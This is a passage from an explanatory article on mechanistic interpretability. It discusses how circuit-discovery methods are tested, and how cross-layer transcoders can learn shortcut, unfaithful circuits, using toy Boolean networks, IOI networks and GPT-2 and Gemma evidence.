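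Even a compiled program does not always have one correct circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens to an attention head, and these are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, so it belongs to the circuit only under the first test. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by the first test but searched for it with methods based on the second. When Miller and colleagues used the same test for both, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses its input.

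Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used networks small enough to reverse-engineer after training. The networks have no MLPs, and their residual stream has eight dimensions. The prompts keep only the names from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For example, the answer after "John Mary John" and a marker is "Mary". With six names, there are only 60 sequences.

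A single attention head could narrow the answer to the two names but gave each a probability of about 50%. Two heads in one layer solved the task perfectly. The first attends to both names and adds roughly "correct + incorrect" to the output. The second adds roughly "correct − incorrect", so the wrong name cancels out when the outputs are summed and the right one remains. Adhikari notes that the two roles aren't completely separate, because the second head also writes a little in the first head's direction.

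A network with two layers of one head each performed similarly but worked differently. Its second head depends on the first head's output. Removing that output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%. Neither network needs GPT-2's long chain of head classes. Good performance on IOI therefore doesn't show which mechanism a model uses, and the same applies to a dictionary that imitates the model.

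### A transcoder that skips a step

Transcoders are especially exposed to this problem because they imitate a computation instead of describing an activation. In an informal and explicitly preliminary note, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random data, a transcoder learned these two terms for each input. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated point, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, it also learned a feature for that point. This feature let the transcoder reproduce the output with fewer active features, but the original layer processes that point in the same way as any other input.

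Olah thought an ordinary transcoder could differ from the model's own computation only to a limited extent, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to produce the right result after each. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study by Lange and colleagues listed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how this freedom can lead to unfaithful circuits.

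They built a network with two MLP layers and four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1. It checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP compares each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for $c$ and $d$ with $g$ and $h$. The second MLP combines the results:

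$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum $e+f+g+h$ is 2 only if both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the two steps are not in doubt.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second MLP read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real MLP does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer and used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which $i$ is 1, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four activated on pairs that were equal and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

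A hand-made example shows how one step can replace two. The term

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Three similar terms cover the other cases in which both pairs differ, and the four together equal $i$ on every allowed input, without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

An intervention reveals the substitution, which comparing outputs could not do because the CLT was right on every possible input in this task. If a researcher erases $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before they reach the second MLP, the original network always gives $i = 0$. The CLT's circuit predicts no change, because its output never depended on them.

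The training loss encourages the shortcut because it rewards accurate outputs and few active features, and a feature that is already active can write to another layer with little added penalty. If the penalty uses the L2 norm of all a feature's output vectors joined together, one feature writing equally strongly to $N$ layers adds about $\sqrt{N}$ to the penalty (3.2 for ten layers), while $N$ separate features add about $N$ (10 for ten layers).

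Lange and colleagues also looked for signs of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1.

The two tools also gave different accounts of how Gemma completes the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The CLT graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features were active on 11 of 20 new lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This is good evidence that the features matter to the model, but nobody knows the full circuit for this prompt, so the CLT's account may be partly right. The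 same doubt applies to Goodfire's greater-than features, none of which seemed to be in layers 10 or 11.

Lange and colleagues propose checking CLTs by comparing them with per-layer transcoders and by interrupting the flow of information between layers. As remedies, they suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, or letting each feature write only to the next few layers. They considered the separate penalty the most promising but had not tested it. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Olah suggests training a transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This removed the memorised point in the toy model, but Olah expects that matching the responses exactly would be undesirable in models with superposition.

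Another reader suggested testing the Boolean network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The hand-made terms above would fail this test, because for $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network gives 1 and the four terms give 0. Lange welcomed the idea but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs on new inputs, since two programs can use different methods and still multiply any numbers correctly. A third reader objected that a one-layer CLT could be faithful because one MLP can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps.

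### What each kind of test can establish

| Test case | What researchers know | What a mismatch means | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 Small | important components, and roughly what they do | an error in either circuit, or a different question | the reference is incomplete |
| InterpBench | the circuit that training imposed | probably an error by the method | one task per model, little superposition |
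| Symbolic IOI networks | nearly the whole mechanism | probably an error by the method | 60 inputs and no MLPs |
| Boolean network | every step | an error by the method | 16 inputs and no attention |

A constructed network can prove that a method is capable of a certain mistake. The Boolean network does this for CLTs, but it can't show how often they make the mistake in a language model, where a lookup table for every input would be impossibly large. Tests on GPT-2 can show whether a method handles superposition, backup heads and features that serve many tasks at once. But a mismatch with a published GPT-2 circuit is only a reason to run another intervention, and the result may be evidence against that circuit, as it was for the position signal.
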